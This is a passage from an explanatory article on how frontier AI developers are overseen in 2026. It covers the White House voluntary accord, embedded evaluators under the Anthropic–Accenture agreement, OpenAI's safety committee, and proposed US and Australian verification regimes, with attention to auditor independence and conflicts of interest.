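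The paper describes money as only one of the open questions. Other problems would remain even if every board member were free of conflicts. Developers currently grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so even an independently funded evaluator can examine only what a company chooses to show. An evaluation body would also hold information of great value to spies, a problem FINRA has never had. Test results can also go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their systems.

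### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report on the new authority, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for each company. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and an internal team checks that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

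The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. These meetings give them a second place to write standards, and include the two companies whose leaders had opposed the federal body.

The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they should apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise, and said he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the accord, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies could therefore influence who oversees them as well as hire their auditors.

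On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Clayton knows the FINRA model well, having led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. The meeting produced the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

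| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, and each company will write its own standards. At first, an auditor may be able to report only whether a company follows its own rules. That is still useful, because a company can break its own rules, but two companies could both receive good reports while meeting very different standards. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

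The choice of auditor is also politically awkward. Trump administration officials had distrusted many of the groups best suited to evaluate AI because those groups had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An evaluator's convictions can bias its work, as money can. But if companies may choose any auditor, a dispute about ideology also gives them a respectable reason to pass over their toughest critics.

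The board committee is a weaker check than its name suggests. Independent directors usually don't work for the company, but they still have legal duties to it and may own its shares. They can discipline an executive who ignores an audit, but are less obviously suited to decide whether the company should give up a profitable model for the sake of people outside it.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

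Some developers also plan to let outside evaluators work alongside their staff. Under a 2026 agreement between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, these "embedded evaluators" would have access similar to an employee's and could see how Anthropic trains a model, decides to release it and applies its safety rules. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in AI evaluation and oversight. Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, will lead the work.

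An embedded evaluator might hear engineers argue about a warning sign during training, or at least know whom to ask about it. An outside tester who receives the finished model for a few weeks may never learn that the argument happened. But evaluators who share an office with the engineers for years may come to see problems as they do.

In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group to sell services based on Anthropic's model, Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. This doesn't mean Faculty's evaluators will soften their findings, but the same kind of conflict is why accounting firms face limits on the other services they may sell to companies they audit.

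The field has no established standards on access, reporting or funding for embedded evaluators. Anthropic has suggested that funding may eventually come from a pooled industry fund or a government-backed scheme, which would at least stop a company from cutting off its own evaluator's funding. It is also discussing pilot programmes with non-profits, including METR.

### OpenAI's safety committee

Since 2024, OpenAI has had a board committee of the kind the accord describes, called the Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on it at first, but left that September when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a model's release until the company deals with the committee's safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the non-profit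 foundation that controls the company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings, but he is not a member of the company's board.

This is more power than any outside auditor has under the White House accord, and the separation from the company's board makes members less likely to have to weigh safety against profit. But members depend on OpenAI for access to its models and staff, and the public learns little about their work. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he couldn't say whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential.

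The Hugging Face attack would be a good test of the committee if its records were public. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. Either the committee heard those concerns, which puts its judgement in question, or it didn't and depended too heavily on what executives chose to pass on.

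| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor under the accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company | Not specified |
| Accenture's embedded evaluators | Anthropic and Accenture, by agreement | Both firms | Anthropic | No settled rule |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board | OpenAI or its foundation | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI |

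### Verification organisations and government evaluators

Congress is considering bills that would put a regulator above such arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

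The word "independent" could cover very different arrangements. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put forward an influential academic version of the idea, in which the government licenses private regulators and each developer must hire one. The developer chooses and pays, as banks did with credit-rating agencies, but the government can withdraw the licence of a regulator that is too lenient. This works only if officials discover the leniency, so they would need to repeat some of the tests themselves. Alternatively, they could assign a verifier to each developer and collect the fees centrally. Verifiers would also need a legal right to see models and publish results, or developers could still control what the public learns. These choices matter particularly under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards and so might leave verifiers to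 decide what is safe enough.

A third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The government would choose the evaluators, who would have access by law rather than by contract.

Australia may be the first country to require frontier developers to accept independent evaluation. Its government announced plans for the requirement in November 2026, along with a new safety regulator to enforce it. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee then recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Since the largest developers train their models elsewhere, the committee suggested that they could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The recommendations don't change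 the law by themselves, and an Australian evaluator would still need US cooperation to inspect a laboratory in California.
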